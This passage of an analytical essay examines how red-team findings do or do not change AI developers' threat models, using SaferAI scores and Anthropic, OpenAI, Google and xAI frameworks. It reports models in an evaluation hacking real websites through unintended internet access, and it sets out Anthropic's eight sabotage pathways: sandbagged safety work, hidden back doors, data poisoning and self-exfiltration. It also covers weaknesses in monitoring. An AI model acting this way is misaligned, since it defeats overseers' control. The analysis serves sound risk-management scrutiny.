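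The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is good. A company could earn a high mark for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. Marking also took judgment, although several researchers reviewed each score. Other graders rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third.

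SaferAI's scores for Anthropic are out of date because they are based on the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers also left out a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, because they considered the older policy more comprehensive.

Even allowing for this, the companies still do poorly on the narrow question of written commitments. A lenient marker might give 50% where a strict one gave 25%, but would hardly mistake a missing commitment for a detailed one.

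### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic now publishes a system card with each major release, as well as Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its models together. According to the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, specialists write up what they have learned about the new model's abilities, and colleagues comment. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the model affects the latest Risk Report. The evidence can include automated tests, uplift trials and red teaming by outside experts. According to the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also uses outside testers' input in its decisions about risk and release.

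Findings can reach a threat model this way, which SaferAI's scores don't reflect. But the process starts from the threat models that Anthropic already has, and the company can skip the expensive parts for weaker models. It tested Sonnet 5 for chemical and biological risks using only automated evaluations. Skipping expert red teaming was reasonable because stronger models had already come out, but it meant there was no expert exploring the model who was likely to notice something unexpected.

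The best guides to practice at OpenAI and Google are the versions of their frameworks that SaferAI assessed, which the companies may have revised since. OpenAI's conditions for tracking a new risk are that it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These conditions keep the list short, but they would probably exclude the case of Marlow's widower, because his estrangement from his daughter is gradual and a phone call might still repair it.

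Google's framework was the only one to cover all four domains that SaferAI looked for, but it leaves a lot to the company's discretion, using phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google also calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and doesn't attach a level of acceptable risk to them. If a tester found that a Google model was pursuing its own aims, there would be no agreed limit against which to judge the finding.

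### From "very low" to "low"

In the Sonnet 5 card of 30 June, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk, the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions, "very low". Six weeks later, the company's August Risk Report rated the risk from its models "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic attributes it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

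Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an evaluation at Anthropic in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review of old records, which it began because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The review's findings led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk.

This is the best-documented case of test results changing a developer's risk assessment, but it doesn't reflect well on red teaming. Anthropic was measuring hacking skill, the test environment was faulty, and nobody read the evidence until later. The incidents also changed the overall rating more than the reasoning behind it. Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution.

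A second revision was closer to what risk-management specialists want. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's protection against biological misuse. When Anthropic found the gap, it downgraded the safety verdict it had published in February, which had depended on the assumption that the safeguard was working. Again, though, red teaming did not uncover the problem.

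### Are eight pathways enough?

The August Risk Report also contains Anthropic's most explicit defence of its threat modelling. Its main threat model concerns a misaligned AI that uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which the AI might do this, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself outside the company's control.

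The argument starts by dividing up the total:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic argues that the second and third terms are low, so that it can concentrate on the first. It then divides the first term into misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, it uses the same formula:

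risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Some red-team findings can be entered directly into a risk estimate. In an invented example, an event has a 10% chance of occurring and would cause 100 units of harm, of which safeguards stop 95%. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 100 × 0.05, or 0.5 units. If testers show that the safeguards stop only half of the harm, the estimate rises to 5 units.

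Anthropic reports one finding of roughly this type. A METR staff member attacked the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic judged that none was as severe as those it already knew about. The finding reached the risk analysis but apparently did not make it more pessimistic. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because it means that Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses.

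A finding that fits none of the eight pathways is harder to place in the risk analysis. Anthropic says its threat modelling is sufficient because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and argues that each pathway it found is either unlikely or likely to be caught in time. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but objects that ruling out eight routes doesn't rule out the rest. Ruling out the eight would be better evidence about other routes if Anthropic had not prepared for them specifically, just as an exam is a better test when the student hasn't seen the questions. Similarly, Marlow's makers could prove that they had weapons, cyberattacks and fraud under control and still learn nothing about the widower.

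The definition of misalignment narrows the search further, because it leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz points out that the events at OpenAI mostly involved harm that models caused incidentally while pursuing something else. A tester who saw a model cause such harm might struggle to match it to any of the eight pathways.

Anthropic could test its list of eight pathways by asking experts who haven't seen it to think of ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, then checking how many of their ideas the list covers. If the experts produced 40 independent ideas and the list covered them all, the 95% upper bound on the share of such ideas outside the list would be about 7.5% (3/40). This test would still depend on experts thinking of the same things as a misaligned model, but it would be better evidence than the company's confidence in its own list.

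Outside reviewers can do some of this work by reading the argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of the February report, with access to redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions, and found a possibility that Anthropic's argument had left out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the August report, but The Next Web reported that it hadn't asked for one.

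Mowshowitz would put the risk at "medium", but the report improved his opinion of Anthropic because the company disclosed much that it could have withheld. Outsiders can criticise the eight pathways in detail only because Anthropic published its reasoning.

### When a company moves the threshold

A finding can also reach the risk analysis and lead to a looser rule. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help some people trying to make these weapons but concludes that the models don't meet the new threshold.

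The narrower wording may be better, since a good search engine could also "significantly help". But Anthropic already knew a lot about its models' abilities when it changed the wording, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was correcting a flaw or making a change that suited the company. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattack. The final framework, published the next month, had no specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. This sequence doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but a log of changes with reasons would have helped to explain it.

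A company can also keep its threshold but question the test result. In an evaluation of autonomous influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but after an influence campaign test in July of a version of Opus 5 without safeguards, Anthropic reported that the model was well below the ability needed to run an operation by itself. The limits of using simulated people presumably applied to that test too. If a company treats low scores as reassuring and high scores as inconclusive, the test can't raise its assessment of the risk.

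### Changes to tests and safeguards

Companies more often respond to a finding by changing a test or a safeguard. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic substantially rewrote its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors". It didn't announce a similar rewrite of its other multi-turn tests. The update shows that information about new threats reaches the people who write test scenarios, but it doesn't show whether that information came from red teamers, real misuse or another source.

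OpenAI strengthened DALL-E's defences after testers got past them, and Microsoft changed the order of its work on Bing chat when it found new risks in its weekly sprints. Both responses were useful, but neither company published its threat model from before and after the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether its understanding of the risk changed along with the product.

### Where findings get lost

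Outsiders can see some of the points where a finding could be lost before it reaches a threat model, but they usually have to infer that one was lost. The table separates what they can see from what they must infer, using Anthropic as the example because it publishes the most detail.

| How a finding could get lost | What Anthropic has documented | What outsiders can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixes it and moves on | In a few extremism tests, Sonnet 5 wrote persuasively in character more readily than Sonnet 4.6 had, and the consumer app's instructions reduced this | No threat model changed |
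| It falls under a policy category with no threat model | Anthropic tests 16 areas of its usage policy separately from catastrophic risks | Few findings cross from one group to the other |
| A separate team holds it | Policy experts read the conversations, while the Responsible Scaling Officer decides on catastrophic risk | The policy experts' surprises may not reach the officer |
| It arrives too late | Anthropic found the internet access in a later review and the gap in its biological filters after eleven months | Earlier discovery might have changed a release |

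The first row is the easiest to mistake for success. Anthropic fixed the problem through its own app's instructions, so the fix doesn't cover people who use the model elsewhere. If the record mentions only that the instructions solved the problem, nobody has a reason to ask who those people are, but writing a threat model for extremism would require it.

Findings can also get lost because nobody has time to read them. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company, researchers review about 50 suspicious records a week by hand. An automated filter chooses these records and reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185. If nearly all the alarms are false, researchers without the filter would have to read roughly 9,250 records a week (50 × 185). But in two cases the filter also discarded most of the true alarms. A red team that produces thousands of automated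 conversations will need a similar filter and is likely to have the same problem.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of problem: those on which scientists haven't reached a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it well. Failing to record a finding belongs in the last group, because hardly anyone would argue against keeping a record. How far one alarming conversation should change an estimated probability is a scientific question that better record-keeping won't resolve.

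The paper is of limited help with the losses in the table because, to keep its scope manageable, it leaves out monitoring and review, and recording and reporting, the activities that ought to catch a lost finding. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems simply because researchers haven't explored it enough. Two of them, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on SaferAI's study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

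### What happens to fraud and extremism

These gaps matter most for everyday harms. According to Stelling and colleagues, nine of the twelve companies track two to four risk domains in their frameworks, usually from among cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left out other domains. Companies test for fraud and violent extremism mainly under their usage policies.

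Meta's framework is one exception, since it lists widespread economic damage from "scaled long-form fraud and scams" among the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. If a novelist red teaming a Meta model found that it could keep a dozen false identities straight, there would be an existing threat model to report the finding under.

At most companies, fraud would have trouble qualifying as a severe enough harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example faced extra fraud losses of $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. At that rate, losses would take almost 14,000 years to reach even $100 billion. Extremism has the same difficulty. If a chatbot encouraged one man to attack strangers with a knife, it would have contributed to a terrible harm, but one far below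 OpenAI's threshold.

The consequences of a finding therefore depend on how the company classifies it. If experts discover that a new Anthropic model is better at designing viruses, the company has to consider how this affects its published risk assessment. When they find that it writes more persuasive extremist monologues, they describe this in the system card, and the company may adjust the app's instructions. No score on the extremism tests automatically leads to a new threat model or delays a release.

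Companies have a decent reason to separate everyday harms from catastrophic risks. A framework that covered every scam would be enormous, and staff might lose sight of the few risks that could kill thousands of people. A developer can also learn from everyday harms after release, since fraud is common enough to provide real cases for checking its estimates.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) shows how this learning can work. It describes real misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud. The company's analysts try to estimate uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. In the invented fraud calculation, the developer had to guess how many more victims a scammer could approach, and estimates of scale from real cases could replace that guess. But most companies say little about how much risk they will accept, even for catastrophes, so there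 would usually be no limit to compare a better estimate of fraud losses against.

Learning from real cases works much less well when the person affected doesn't know anything is wrong. A fraud victim eventually notices the missing money, but the welder and the widower probably won't complain to Marlow's makers, because each thinks Marlow is the only one who listens.
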